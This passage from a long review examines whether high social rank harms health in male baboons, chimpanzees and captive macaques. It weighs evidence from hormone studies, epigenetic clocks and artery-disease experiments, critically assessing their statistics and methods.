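Friendships with females had a larger and more certain effect on survival than rank. A male whose grooming bonds with females were one standard deviation stronger than usual for his age had a 28 per cent lower risk of death. If both estimates are right, a male one standard deviation above the norm in both rank and bonds would have 0.81 times the average risk (1.13 for rank × 0.72 for bonds). High rank is therefore compatible with a long life, at least for males that have strong bonds with females. Both findings are correlations, however, and healthy males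 may simply be better at keeping friends.

Glucocorticoids do not fit the pattern of extra deaths across ranks. In the 2011 study, they were lowest in betas and other males just below alpha. If they were the main cause, these males should have lived longest, but the risk of death increased steadily with rank. Testosterone does increase steadily with rank, and like glucocorticoids it weakens immunity at high levels. However, the survival model assumed a steady trend and had no separate term for alphas, so if only alphas die young, it would attribute some of their extra risk to other high-ranking males.

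### Glucocorticoids and survival in females

The evidence from Amboseli that glucocorticoids predict death comes from females, which are easier to follow through life because they stay in one group. *Glucocorticoid exposure predicts survival in female baboons* (Campos, Archie and colleagues, 2021) used 14,173 samples from 242 females, typically seven per female per year. It modelled each female's hormone levels over her adult life together with her risk of death.

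A simulated female who is alive at 14 has an even chance of reaching 19.6 years if her glucocorticoids stay at the 90th percentile for her age throughout adulthood, and 25.0 years if they stay at the 10th. The difference of 5.4 years is about a quarter of a female's life expectancy at adulthood.

Dying animals often have high stress hormones, which could link high hormones to early death even if the hormones did no harm. The researchers tested whether a steep rise in glucocorticoids predicted death, as it should if illness were driving both. They found no sign that it did, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule it out. Higher lifelong exposure was also linked to shorter survival, which is hard to explain by a final illness alone. Unrecorded hardship could still explain both the high hormones and the early deaths.

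In females, each increase of one unit in the natural logarithm of glucocorticoids, meaning levels about 2.7 times as high, multiplied the risk of death by 2.83. At that rate, an alpha male whose levels are 6 per cent higher than other males' would have about a 6 per cent higher risk of death, and the 10.6 per cent difference in the table above would raise the risk by about 11 per cent. Nobody knows whether males respond as females do, and the female estimate is itself imprecise. But the calculation shows that the 5.4-year figure does not apply to alphas, because the simulated females' levels differed roughly threefold throughout adulthood, whereas an alpha's levels are slightly raised for as long as he holds the position.

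### A clock in the DNA

A different measure of wear, called an epigenetic clock, suggests a larger effect of rank. As an animal ages, chemical tags called methyl groups appear on some parts of its DNA and disappear from others. Anderson, Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *High social status males experience accelerated epigenetic aging in wild baboons*, measured these tags at 458,504 sites in blood from 245 Amboseli baboons, then used a statistical procedure to select the 573 sites that together best predicted age. The difference between an animal's predicted and true ages shows whether its DNA looks old or young for its years.

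On average, the clock estimated alpha males to be 10.95 months older than they were, which is 11.5 per cent of a male's expected adult lifespan in Amboseli. Across all ranks, each step up added about four weeks to a male's estimated age. The estimate for any one male is typically off by about ten months, so it can't show whether a particular alpha has aged quickly. The effect appears only in averages over many animals.

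Rank was also linked to the clock within individuals. Fourteen males gave blood twice, and 13 of them had changed rank in between. Males generally had a higher predicted age for their actual age in the sample taken when they ranked higher. One male rose from 18th to alpha in under ten months, and his predicted age increased by 2.6 years over that time. Two males had a lower predicted age in their second sample than in their first, and both had some of the steepest falls in rank.

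These reversals don't fit easily with the usual idea that ageing is lasting, accumulated damage. The title of Ryan and Kuzawa's (2021) commentary on the study, *The temporary cost of dominance*, may be a better description. The clock may partly measure the current state of the immune system. Its sites often lie near genes whose activity changes when blood cells are exposed to bacteria, and high-ranking males in Amboseli have more active inflammation genes. A male whose immune activity falls after he loses rank might therefore look younger on the clock without having repaired any damage.

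It is also unclear how the clock relates to lifespan. Ryan and Kuzawa note that people who are epigenetically old for their age tend to die sooner. In Amboseli, however, females' epigenetic age was not linked to two of the best predictors of their lifespan, hardship in early life and the strength of their social bonds. An alpha whose epigenetic age is 11 months higher will therefore not necessarily die 11 months sooner.

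### Does high rank cause the wear?

High-ranking males may age faster because of what they do while they hold high rank, or because they are males who invest heavily in competing and would age faster at any rank. Anderson and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that rank is a marker of a male's competitiveness. They point out that heavily muscled males also looked old for their age, even compared with others of the same rank. Earlier work in Amboseli also found that the patterns of gene activity typical of high-ranking males tend to appear before the males reach high rank, so high rank is unlikely to have caused them.

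Fixed differences in how hard males compete can't be the whole explanation, because the same male looked older on the epigenetic clock when his rank was high and had higher glucocorticoids as alpha than as beta. For competitiveness to explain this, it would have to change over a male's life. A young male might put on muscle, start to look older on the clock, and then rise in rank because of the muscle. The harm would then come from preparing to compete, so males who put on muscle but fail to rise should show it too, whereas they should not if it comes from holding rank. The Amboseli data partly support both explanations, since rank and body mass each predicted epigenetic age after the researchers adjusted for the other. Among the males sampled more than once, though, the link with rank was no longer statistically clear after adjusting for body mass, perhaps because there were only 14 of them.

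Rank depends on fighting ability, so sick males rarely reach the top. If rank had no effect on survival, high-ranking males should therefore live longer than others because they are healthier. Instead, they seem to live slightly shorter lives, which is some evidence that high rank shortens life, and the true effect may be larger than 13 per cent. High-ranking males also heal faster from wounds, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in health but unsurprising if they were the healthiest males to begin with.

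Female baboons inherit their rank. High-ranking females did not look older on the epigenetic clock or die younger, so high rank alone does not seem to speed up ageing. The signs of faster ageing appear in high-ranking males, who have to fight for rank and guard mates, but the sexes differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that fighting and guarding are the cause.

The two main studies of males also measured rank differently. The survival study compared each male's rank with that of other males his age. Anderson and colleagues found that a similar measure did not predict the clock, but actual rank did. An old male in fifth place, unusually high for his age, would count as high-ranking in the survival study but not in the clock study. The two studies therefore did not measure the same effect, and their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

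A May 2026 paper on the Amboseli baboons, listed among Alberts's publications in Duke University's *Scholarly Works*, bears on the idea of a "live fast, die young" strategy. Its title reports that lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated. If the correlation is positive, as the wording suggests, genes that help a baboon survive also tend to help it leave more young. Inherited strategies that trade years of life for offspring should produce a negative correlation. But a baboon that lives longer has more time to breed, which would by itself produce some of the positive correlation, and a trade-off could still exist in males alone.

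### What ends an alpha's tenure

Gesquiere, Learn and colleagues report that an alpha in Amboseli usually keeps his position for a relatively short period. They don't say how many months, but their data allow a rough estimate. They compared the aggression of 54 pairs of alphas and betas, each observed for at least three months. Five groups over nine years make at most 540 group-months, so the average pairing lasted ten months or less. An alpha's own tenure can be longer, since he may outlast several betas. Sapolsky found an average tenure of about a year in the Masai Mara, which is probably a fair guide for Amboseli.

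Nearly all alphas who lose their position within a year must lose it for some reason other than death from the physical strain of high rank. Half of the males who reach adulthood die between the ages of 8 and 13, an annual death rate of roughly 11 to 13 per cent. A 13 per cent higher risk would add one or two deaths per hundred males each year. Even if alphas rank two standard deviations above the norm, the increase would be about three per hundred.

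That reason could still be physical, since an alpha who has spent months short of energy may be weaker when a challenger arrives. Gesquiere, Learn and colleagues suspected that poor health also limits alphas' mating success. Under the simplest model of mating, the alpha takes the only fertile female, and the beta gets a chance only when there are two. Real alphas often get less than their predicted share of matings, and betas get slightly more than theirs. The researchers proposed that high levels of glucocorticoids and testosterone may explain the alphas' shortfall.

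Competition from rivals could explain the shortfall just as well. Alberts, Watts and Altmann (2003), in *Queuing and queue-jumping*, found that rank stopped predicting mating success when a group had many adult males, when those males differed greatly in age, or when alphas held their position only briefly. The first two conditions describe the alpha's competition rather than his health, and a short tenure can result from strong challengers as easily as from the alpha's exhaustion. Males usually reach their highest rank between the ages of 7 and 12 and then decline, so younger males keep reaching their prime as an alpha leaves his.

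No published Amboseli study seems to have tested whether physical wear shortens an alpha's tenure. The Amboseli Baboon Research Project's publication list runs into 2026, and the January 2025 paper is still the latest on it about male rank and hormones. Its data include T3 and monthly rank for the same males over 14 years, so the data for a first test may already exist. If energy shortage causes alphas to lose their rank, those with falling T3 should lose it sooner than other alphas of the same age who face equally strong rivals.

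## Male chimpanzees in Uganda and Ivory Coast: what aggression costs

In Amboseli, alpha baboons who threatened or attacked other males more often did not have higher stress hormone levels. At Kanyawara, a community of wild chimpanzees in Uganda's Kibale National Park, aggression seems to be the main reason high-ranking males have more cortisol than low-ranking ones. Researchers at two other sites, Ngogo in the same park and Taï in Ivory Coast, found no clear link between rank and cortisol, and they disagree with the Kanyawara team about why.

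### How males win and hold rank

A male chimpanzee spends his life in the community where he was born, among the same rivals. He also depends on them, because the males of a community defend its territory together. The community spends most of its time split into parties whose membership keeps changing, so two males may go a long time without meeting.

Most male aggression consists of displays. In a charging display, a male runs upright with his hair on end, drags or throws branches, slaps the ground and bangs on the buttresses of large trees. Muller and colleagues sometimes saw males panting afterwards. Chases and attacks are less common, though males occasionally kill one another. According to *Female Affiliation and Status in Semi‐Free‐Ranging Chimpanzees* (2026), wild males who form more coalitions tend to rank higher. Coalitions also make fights unpredictable, since a male who attacks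 a weaker rival can end up fleeing from that rival's allies.

A dominant male chimpanzee can't know what alliances other males formed while he was away. Muller and colleagues think this is why dominant males keep displaying even when nobody is challenging them, and a large share of aggression does occur when parties reunite. They would not expect the same in species that live in stable groups. An alpha baboon's troop stays together, so he has less need to reassert himself, which may be why aggression was unrelated to stress hormones in Amboseli.

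Chimpanzees have no breeding season, and males cannot predict when a female will next be fertile. A female's rump swells around the time she is fertile, and males compete mainly for mothers with full swellings. High-ranking males father more young than others, but *The costs of dominance* (Muehlenbein and Watts 2010) calls this advantage only moderate in communities with more than a few adult males. *Urinary C-peptide levels in male bonobos* (Surbeck 2015) notes that males who compete for mates all year may have fewer chances to recover lost energy than males with a mating season.

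### Twenty years of samples from Kanyawara

In a one-year study published in 2004, the Kanyawara researchers found that cortisol, aggression and rank rose together. But they had not measured hierarchy stability, and they could not separate brief rises in cortisol from lasting ones. For the 2021 study, Muller and colleagues used 8,029 urine samples from 20 adult males, from 1997 to 2017. They counted the hierarchy as unstable for the four weeks before any two adult males swapped ranks. Males swapped 145 times, which made 35 per cent of days unstable. This definition is broad because a swap between the two lowest males counts as much as one that displaces the alpha.

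Their model predicts the natural logarithm of the cortisol level, so each coefficient converts into a percentage:

| Difference | Coefficient | Change in cortisol |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha compared with the lowest-ranking male, stable period | 0.494 | +64% |
| Fertile mother in the party | 0.176 | +19% |
| Unstable period, male of average rank | 0.042 | +4% |
| Ten years older | 0.080 | +8% |
| Diet all ripe fruit instead of none | −0.012 | −1% (no clear effect) |

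Instability had no effect on the lowest-ranking males, and its effect grew with rank. An alpha's cortisol rose by roughly 11 per cent, if the average rank in the data was near the middle of the scale. Being alpha had no separate effect, so a beta chimpanzee seems to be affected nearly as much as the alpha. In Amboseli, by contrast, the alpha had higher levels than the males just below him, who had the lowest levels of all.

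The estimated effect of rank is large but imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 18 to 128 per cent. The effect of a fertile mother is smaller and much more certain, at 16 to 22 per cent. The males also varied a great deal in how their cortisol changed with rank. The estimated variation is wide enough that about one male in five would have lower cortisol at high rank than at low rank. Among Sapolsky's baboons, too, some dominant males had much lower cortisol than others.

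Surprisingly, the two males who swapped ranks showed no greater rise in cortisol than the rest. Muller and colleagues explain that a young male first challenges the lowest-ranking males, who are often elderly, and moves on to stronger ones if he wins. A swap at the bottom is therefore an early warning for the males at the top, who have the most rank to lose. A simpler possibility is that swaps happen when the whole community is restless, since aggression also rose in these periods.

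The lack of a food effect was also unexpected, because the 2004 study had reported high cortisol when food was scarce. That scarcity was extreme. For four months in 1998, fruit made up only 20 per cent of feeding observations, the lowest in 25 years, compared with an average of 64 per cent. In ordinary lean periods the chimpanzees seem to manage on piths and herbs. Even in 1998, none of 926 urine samples contained ketones, which appear when the body is burning fat.

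### Testing the three hypotheses

The results went against the stress-of-subordination hypothesis, since low-ranking males did not have higher cortisol than dominants and were not more affected by a shortage of fruit. They also went against Cavigelli and Caruso's compromise, which predicts lower cortisol in dominant males during quiet periods, because high-ranking males had higher cortisol even when ranks were stable and no fertile mother was in the party. Muller and colleagues concluded that the costs-of-dominance hypothesis fits best.

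However, dominant males at Kanyawara kept displaying far more than other chimpanzees even in stable periods, so those periods were not restful for them. The compromise could still be right in species where a secure male can relax between contests.

### Giving and receiving aggression

To find out what linked rank to cortisol, Muller and colleagues counted the aggression each male gave and received each month from 2005 to 2017. Alphas directed nearly four times as much aggression at others as the lowest-ranking males did, and were chased and attacked less than a quarter as often. When the hierarchy was unstable for a whole month, males directed about 20 per cent more aggression at others than in a stable month and received about 45 per cent more.

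Each chase or attack that a male received was associated with about five times as large a rise in cortisol as each act of aggression he gave, but males gave aggression about ten times as often as they received it. For example, the lowest-ranking male might give 10 acts in a month and receive 4, while the alpha gives 40 and receives 1. With each received act counted five times, the lowest male's total is 10 + 20 = 30 and the alpha's is 40 + 5 = 45. The alpha avoids most attacks, but the cortisol rise he avoids is smaller than the rise associated with his extra displays.

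The five-to-one ratio probably exaggerates how much worse it is to be the victim. The count of aggression received included only chases and attacks, while the count of aggression given also included displays and arm waves, which are milder.

Once the researchers included aggression in the model, rank no longer clearly predicted cortisol. Its coefficient was 0.132 in this monthly model, compared with 0.494 in the model of single samples. This fits the idea that dominant males have high cortisol because they are aggressive, but the monthly estimate is too uncertain to establish it. The effect of rank could still be as large as in the single-sample model.

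Males' cortisol rose when fertile mothers were present, even after the researchers controlled for aggression, probably because the males lost feeding time. Males of every rank watched these females and each other closely, and an earlier Kanyawara study found that they fed for about an hour less per day, a drop of 25.5 per cent. They did not compensate with better food. Low-ranking males therefore also bear much of the strain of competing for mates, although they father fewer young.

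Monthly averages can't show that aggression causes the rise in cortisol. *Single Aggressive Interactions Increase Urinary Glucocorticoid Levels in Wild Male Chimpanzees* (Wittig, Crockford and colleagues, 2015) provides stronger evidence. The researchers followed nine males in Uganda's Budongo Forest for six hours after single events, and compared urine that reflected the event with urine that reflected the time just before it. After 14 aggressive encounters, glucocorticoids averaged 112 per cent of the earlier level. After 10 rests they averaged 85 per cent, as cortisol normally falls during the day. Aggressors and victims showed similar rises, though the sampled male was the aggressor in only four of the 14 encounters.

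High-ranking males had larger rises in cortisol, by about five percentage points per rank. The length of an encounter made no clear difference, and Wittig and colleagues inferred that psychological factors mattered more than the energy used. However, no encounter lasted more than three minutes, so an effect of length would have been hard to detect. The alpha's three readings also varied widely, from 82 to 170 per cent, so a few events can't settle much. The short encounters do support part of the inference, since a minute or two of running probably uses little energy. A male may release cortisol to prepare for a longer fight, even if none follows.

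### Energy and illness

High-ranking males at Kanyawara seem to have less energy to spare. Emery Thompson, Muller and colleagues (2009), in *Urinary C-peptide tracks seasonal and individual variation in energy balance*, measured C-peptide, a marker of energy balance, in 519 urine samples from 13 adult males. The top four males had lower levels than the rest in 13 of 14 seasons between 1998 and 2005, whether or not fruit was plentiful. The lowest-ranking males had the highest levels, and the alpha had among the lowest. The same male was alpha throughout, so his low levels may be due to something about him rather than his rank.

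The researchers corrected for dilution by dividing by creatinine. Muller and colleagues later criticised the use of this method in the Taï study because it makes muscular males' hormone levels look too low. At Kanyawara, it could make dominant males' C-peptide look low if they were more muscular than other adults. The bias is probably smaller here because the study included no males under 15. Moreover, adult males' body weight was unrelated to rank at Gombe in Tanzania.

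That result from Gombe also suggests that dominant males do not waste away, as does the absence of ketones at Kanyawara. Their low C-peptide is best understood as a sign of a smaller energy surplus, not starvation. C-peptide is an imperfect guide to food supply, however. It rose with the amount of fruit in the Kanyawara males' diet, but *Integrated behavioral and metabolically flexible responses of wild orangutans* found no such link with fruit availability in a peatland forest.

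A thin margin could matter when a male falls ill. In March 2001 a respiratory disease spread through Kanyawara, and 19 of the 22 chimpanzees observed that month had severe symptoms. The males' favourite fruit was abundant, yet their C-peptide fell to some of the lowest levels in the study, presumably because fighting the infection used so much energy. Respiratory disease is the leading cause of death in chimpanzees, and Muller and colleagues cite earlier work at Kanyawara in which high rank was a risk factor for it in older males, but not in younger males or females. This is the most direct sign that high rank harms male chimpanzees' health. If the harm comes late in life, though, a male may already have fathered most of his young, and the harm would do little to limit competition in his prime.

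### Testosterone and worms at Ngogo

Ngogo is about 10 kilometres from Kanyawara and has a much larger community, with 24 adult males at the time of the study. Muehlenbein and Watts collected 67 faecal samples from 22 of them over three months in 2002. The hierarchy was stable, with no major challenges. High-ranking males displayed much more often and had higher testosterone, but their cortisol was no higher.

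High-ranking males also carried more kinds of parasitic worm. The researchers counted species in each sample, not worms, so a male with a heavy infection of one species would score lower than a male with light infections of three. Rank had no clear relationship with single-celled parasites. Muehlenbein and Watts suggest that testosterone weakens the immune responses that clear worms, and that such effects may shorten an alpha's tenure, but they tested neither idea. High-ranking males might also pick up more parasites because they mate more and have more social contact.

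Each male gave only one to five samples, so the lack of a link with cortisol is weak evidence. Muller and colleagues add that the study did not report whether fertile females were present. High rank might also be less stressful at Ngogo, where high-ranking males received more grooming and more support in fights. Muehlenbein and Watts thought this might keep their cortisol down. *Social support reduces stress hormone levels in wild chimpanzees* makes this plausible, since it found that chimpanzees at Budongo had lower glucocorticoids when they were with a close partner than with another companion, including during encounters with neighbouring groups.

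Food is another possible reason. Emery Thompson and colleagues found that Ngogo males had higher C-peptide than Kanyawara males, as expected given that Ngogo has about twice the density of fruiting trees. A well-fed male may be able to display often without straining his energy reserves. But ordinary changes in fruit supply made no difference to cortisol at Kanyawara, which counts against this explanation.

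### The dispute over Taï

The Taï study, published in 2019, is harder to dismiss. The researchers followed two communities for about 17 months and analysed 983 urine samples from 10 males. As at the Ugandan sites, high-ranking males were more aggressive. Yet neither rank nor aggression clearly predicted cortisol, whether the hierarchy was stable or unstable, although cortisol rose in males of all ranks during unstable periods.

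Muller and colleagues first object that the study had very few adult males. Only two in one community and three in the other were fully adult throughout, and the rest were adolescents for some or all of the study. A dominant male with one or two adult rivals may find them easy to predict. This explanation does not fit well with events in one of the communities, where even with few rivals the alpha changed twice, and the second change left ranks unsettled for almost five months.

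Their second objection is that the creatinine correction may have hidden an effect of rank by overstating the cortisol of low-ranking adolescents. The Taï researchers adjusted for age, which should remove some of the bias, but males of the same age can differ in muscle mass. They could settle this by correcting the samples for specific gravity instead. The objection does not affect the finding about instability, which comes from comparing the same males at different times.

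The Taï and Kanyawara results on rank differ less than they seem to. The Taï estimate implies that an alpha has about 33 per cent more cortisol than the lowest-ranking male. If rank had no effect, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the researchers rightly did not count it as a finding. But the estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with the 64 per cent difference found at Kanyawara. Ten males were too few to show whether the two populations differ.

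The findings on instability are easier to reconcile. At Taï, the researchers separated minor instability, when two males swapped ranks, from major instability, when the alpha changed or at least three males were involved. Cortisol was about 49 per cent higher during major instability than in stable periods. During minor instability it was about 7 per cent higher, which could easily be due to chance. That is close to the 4 per cent difference at Kanyawara, where any rank swap counted as instability and most unstable days were probably minor by the Taï definition. The communities may still differ, however. *Turn-taking in grooming interactions of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) in the wild* (2025) notes that some have more despotic male hierarchies than others, and a steeper hierarchy might take more effort to maintain.

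### Holding back when ranks are uncertain

Taï males showed about 29 per cent less aggression during major upheavals than in stable periods. Their aggression was also milder, with attacks falling from 6 to 3 per cent of all aggressive acts. Low-ranking males received less aggression than in stable periods, while high-ranking males received about the same amount.

Sapolsky's baboon study left open whether uncertainty or fighting raised cortisol during the upheaval of 1981, and the Taï results help answer that question. At Taï, cortisol rose while aggression fell, so more fighting can't be the reason and uncertainty is the likelier one. The males might also have eaten less or moved more while watching each other, and cortisol alone would not show whether they did.

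The Max Planck Society's *Social insecurity also stresses chimpanzees* suggests that males held back to avoid injury when fights were likely to escalate, and that this restraint may have let them keep cooperating against neighbouring communities. With so few adults, an injury to one would have been a serious loss to all of them. If this is right, the expected harm from fighting limited how males competed before any of them was hurt. By contrast, an alpha baboon that loses energy while guarding a female can bear the loss without changing what he does.

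The evidence comes from only three major upheavals, one of them much longer than the others. An earlier study of one of the same communities found more aggression during an unstable period, as did the much longer study at Kanyawara. Killings are rarer at Taï than at most sites, and the worst of the 12 injuries that observers recorded during the study was a lost ear. Males there held back even though fights seem to be less dangerous than elsewhere, so the two sites do not fit a simple rule that danger produces restraint. The males' restraint may be the reason fights at Taï are less dangerous.

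The fall in aggression may also have a more ordinary cause that does not involve fear of injury. Many displays serve to remind others of a settled rank, and a male who no longer knows his rank has less reason to make them. Pant-grunts, the calls subordinates use to acknowledge a superior, also became rarer during the longest upheaval.

Whatever the cause of this restraint, males still competed for status and changed ranks. In the less stable community, the share of their aggression aimed at higher-ranking rivals rose from 13 to 35 per cent. They competed less violently, but their cortisol suggests they were under more strain. Chimpanzees can also ease tension without giving up a contest. Rosen (2026), in *Ape cuddles could prevent conflicts*, reports that both chimpanzees and bonobos turn to group members for physical comfort in tense moments.

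In bonobos, too, the strain of high rank is not necessarily constant. Muller and colleagues list them among the species in which high-ranking males are more aggressive mainly when competing for mates, and in which rank and glucocorticoid levels are correlated at those times.

Expected costs may deter high-ranking chimpanzees less than others. *Chimpanzee Risk-Taking and Rank* (Primatology.net, 2026) describes a study in which caregivers rated 86 sanctuary chimpanzees' willingness to take risks from 0 to 4. Those in the top fifth of their group averaged 2.8, and the lowest-ranking animals averaged 1.5. The caregivers knew which animals were dominant, which could have biased their ratings. If the difference is real, boldness may help animals rise in rank, or high rank may make them bolder because others usually give way to them.

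## Captive macaques: experiments that changed group membership or rank

In the field studies of baboons and chimpanzees, researchers did not assign ranks, so the effects of rank are hard to separate from earlier differences in health and competitiveness. Researchers can avoid part of this problem with captive macaques. They decide which animals live together and for how long, feed them all the same diet, give some of them a drug, and examine their arteries at the end.

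Most of these experiments randomised group membership but not rank. When researchers put five unfamiliar males together, the males settle among themselves who is dominant. Comparing stable groups with reshuffled ones is therefore a true experiment, but comparing dominants with subordinates within a group has much the same weakness as field data. Only some experiments on females also changed the animals' ranks.

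### Reshuffled groups of males

The best-known experiments used cynomolgus (long-tailed) macaques. These monkeys develop atherosclerosis, a build-up of fatty deposits in the artery walls, when fed a fatty diet. It is most dangerous in the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle. Researchers measure it after death by slicing the arteries crosswise and calculating the area of thickened lining in square millimetres.

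Kaplan and others (1982) kept 30 male macaques in six groups of five on a fatty diet for 22 months. Half the males stayed with the same companions, and the researchers repeatedly reshuffled the other half. According to *The Monkey Puzzle*, a systematic review of such experiments (Petticrew and Davey Smith, 2012), neither rank nor reshuffling by itself made a difference to artery disease. But dominant males in reshuffled groups had more of it than the subordinates in their own groups and more than dominant males in stable groups.

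Subordinate males in reshuffled groups also had to deal with strangers repeatedly, so if uncertainty alone caused the damage, their arteries should have suffered too. Disease was concentrated in dominants, which suggests that the harm came from repeatedly winning high rank or from having more to lose each time. Instability also appears to have affected these dominants more than the high-ranking males among Sapolsky's wild baboons, which only lost their usual advantage in the unstable season.

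Petticrew and Davey Smith found six experiments that tested the effect of reshuffling on artery disease:

| Year | Monkeys in the comparison | Disease in reshuffled groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 30 males | More, but only in dominants |
| 1983 | 30 males on a low-fat diet | More |
| 1984 | 23 females | No difference |
| 1991 | 33 males, with results only for a low-cholesterol diet | No difference |
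| 1993 | 83 males | More, in those on a fatty diet |
| 2003 | 71 males | No difference |

Petticrew and Davey Smith treat the 1984 experiment as a failure to confirm the earlier results in males, but it included males only in stable groups, so it could not show how reshuffling affects them. Of the five remaining experiments on males, two found more disease after reshuffling, one found more only in dominant males, and two found no difference. The 2003 result is the hardest to dismiss because it came from one of the larger experiments and the males ate a fatty diet.

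Social upheaval may also affect how arteries work without adding to the deposits in them. A healthy artery widens in response to acetylcholine, a chemical messenger. In the 1991 experiment, infusing acetylcholine widened the coronary arteries of males in stable groups by about 2 per cent but narrowed those of males in reshuffled groups by about 10 per cent, although the deposits were similar in size. An artery that narrows when it should widen can leave the heart short of blood when it is working hardest.

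This kind of damage may be temporary. Williams, Kaplan and Manuck (1993), in *Effects of psychosocial stress on endothelium-mediated dilation of atherosclerotic arteries*, kept some monkeys in unstable groups for the first half of a 36-month experiment and others for the second half. Artery widening was impaired in monkeys whose groups were currently unstable, but not in those whose groups had been unstable only in the past. If the same is true in the wild, part of the harm from an upheaval would disappear once ranks settled.

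### A drug that protected dominant males

In *Social behavior and gender in biomedical investigations using monkeys*, Kaplan, Adams and colleagues (1991) suspected that each reshuffle activated the sympathetic nerves, the faster of the two stress systems, in dominant males. They thought the surges in blood flow and the accompanying changes in metabolism damaged the arteries.

In 1987 Kaplan and colleagues reported a test using propranolol, a beta-blocker, which blocks some of the receptors through which adrenaline and noradrenaline act on the heart. They kept 30 males in groups of five, fed them all a fatty diet, and changed their companions every month for 26 months. Half the males had propranolol mixed into their food. Dominants had clearly more disease than subordinates among the untreated males, but rank made no difference among the treated ones.

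Only 24 of the 30 males completed the trial, about six in each of four groups (dominant or subordinate, treated or untreated). If the drug affected dominants and subordinates equally, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The researchers had correctly predicted which males would benefit, which makes the result more convincing than that percentage alone would.

It is less clear how the drug protected the arteries. Its benefit did not depend on blood fats, blood pressure or resting heart rate. Yet heart rate seems to matter in this species. Kaplan and colleagues also found more coronary disease in males with high heart rates, and males whose heart rate fell after surgeons destroyed the heart's natural pacemaker developed less than half as much disease as other males. The harm may come from surges in heart rate during confrontations, which would explain why resting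 measurements missed it. But the trial included only 24 males, so it could not rule out a modest contribution from resting heart rate.

*The pathogenicity of behavior and its neuroendocrine mediation* (1995) adds evidence for surges. The monkeys whose hearts reacted most strongly to stress developed the most disease. Social stress also injured the lining of the arteries, and blocking the same receptors prevented the injury.

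Cortisol may therefore be the wrong hormone to measure for studying whether high rank damages the heart. A dominant baboon or chimpanzee could have normal cortisol and still have frequent surges in heart rate that harm his arteries. None of the field studies of rank and cortisol would detect these surges.

The drug also provided an unplanned test of whether artery damage limits competition. *The effect of propranolol on behavioral interactions among adult male cynomolgus monkeys* (1989) reports a year of observations of 27 kinds of social behaviour in 30 males under the same treatment. Propranolol lowered heart rate and blood pressure but had no effect on dominance, aggressiveness or grooming. Dominant males competed as before but had less artery damage, so the drug had not protected them by making them calmer.

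If the damage had been holding the untreated males back, the treated ones should have competed harder, but they did not. This is some of the best evidence that high rank can cause serious harm without that harm limiting competition. The result is not surprising, because early artery disease causes no symptoms, so a monkey cannot detect it. Propranolol also blunts the pounding heartbeat that an animal can feel, yet the treated males did not become bolder. But the males were caged and studied for only a year, so the experiment could not have shown whether wild males with diseased hearts lose rank sooner or die before younger rivals displace them.

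### The opposite pattern in females

Among females, subordinates usually had more diseased arteries than dominants, whether or not their groups were stable. In *Premenopausal social status and hormone exposure predict postmenopausal atherosclerosis in female monkeys* (2002), researchers classified 177 females as dominant or subordinate, removed their ovaries after 26 months to imitate menopause, and examined their arteries about three years later. Among females that had received no hormones, former subordinates had about twice as much coronary disease as former dominants. This difference could have arisen before the operation and persisted, or it could have developed afterwards if the females kept their ranks.

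Low rank may have harmed females' arteries by suppressing ovarian function, a route that has no counterpart in males. Low-ranking females often had poorly functioning ovaries. Female macaques, like women before menopause, are relatively resistant to coronary disease, and Kaplan and colleagues report that anything that impaired the ovaries tended to weaken this protection. Removing the ovaries worsened the disease, oestrogen replacement prevented the worsening, and pregnancy, when oestrogen is high, greatly reduced the disease.

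High rank did not harm females in the way it harmed males in unstable groups. However, these comparisons do not show that low rank caused the disease, because a female with poor health and irregular cycles might be more likely to end up subordinate.

An experiment by Shively and Clarkson, published in 1994, came closer to testing cause. They put 48 females at random into groups of four and waited eight weeks for ranks to settle. Then they housed the dominants together and the subordinates together. In a group made up only of dominants some had to fall, and in a group made up only of subordinates some had to rise. This produced four sets of females, 42 of which survived to the end:

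| Rank before regrouping | Rank after | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Dominant | 11 |
| Dominant | Subordinate | 11 |
| Subordinate | Dominant | 8 |
| Subordinate | Subordinate | 12 |

Other researchers usually quote a 500 per cent increase in disease in the females that fell in rank. Petticrew and Davey Smith trace this figure to averages of about 0.19 square millimetres in females that fell and 0.035 in females that kept their rank, high or low. The first average is about 5.4 times the second, an increase of roughly 440 per cent. Researchers less often mention that females that rose had 44 per cent more disease than those that stayed subordinate. Shively and Clarkson themselves pointed out that arteries worsened after a change in either direction.

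If both results are right, rising in rank also harms the arteries, though much less than falling does, and a low-ranking female that stayed low would have healthier arteries than one that rose. But the averages come from a statistical model that adjusted for thigh size and cholesterol and corrected for a few extreme values. In the unadjusted data, Petticrew and Davey Smith saw no meaningful link between rank and disease. A 44 per cent difference between groups of 8 and 12 females is far too little evidence to rely on.

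The regrouping was not fully random either. The researchers ensured that half the dominant females would fall in rank, but the monkeys determined which ones. The females that fell were probably weaker and might have developed more disease anyway, which could make falling look more harmful than it was. This bias cannot easily explain the extra disease in females that rose, since they were presumably the stronger members of their groups.

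### How much weight the artery studies can bear

In 2009 the laboratory behind these experiments pooled its data from 11 investigations, covering 219 males and 200 females, compared with 27 males and 16 females in the original findings. Dominant females still had reliably less disease than subordinates. Dominant males had more disease than subordinates when researchers kept reshuffling their groups. In stable groups they tended to have less, but this difference could have been due to chance.

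The effect in males appeared in reshuffled groups that also contained a female with an oestrogen implant, which made her attractive to the males. The dominant males were therefore competing for a mate as well as for rank. Similarly, one upheaval in the mandrill study fell in the mating season. Reshuffling may damage a dominant male's arteries only when males have something besides rank to compete for, such as a mate.

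The pooled data came from the laboratory that had made the original claims. Pooling made the estimates more precise, but it could not correct any fault the experiments shared. No other laboratory had repeated the work, and nobody had confirmed the results in another species prone to the disease.

Petticrew and Davey Smith searched the literature up to November 2010, found 14 studies of coronary disease and either rank or social stress in monkeys, and concluded that the evidence for a link with rank was limited. Only three of the studies reported that the people measuring the arteries did not know which animals they came from, and none had a sample size calculated in advance. Researchers often ran many statistical tests on few monkeys, which makes chance findings likely. Yet 38 of the 60 papers that cited Shively and Clarkson's experiment were about social differences in human health, and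 they usually cited it to support the claim that low status is harmful in itself.

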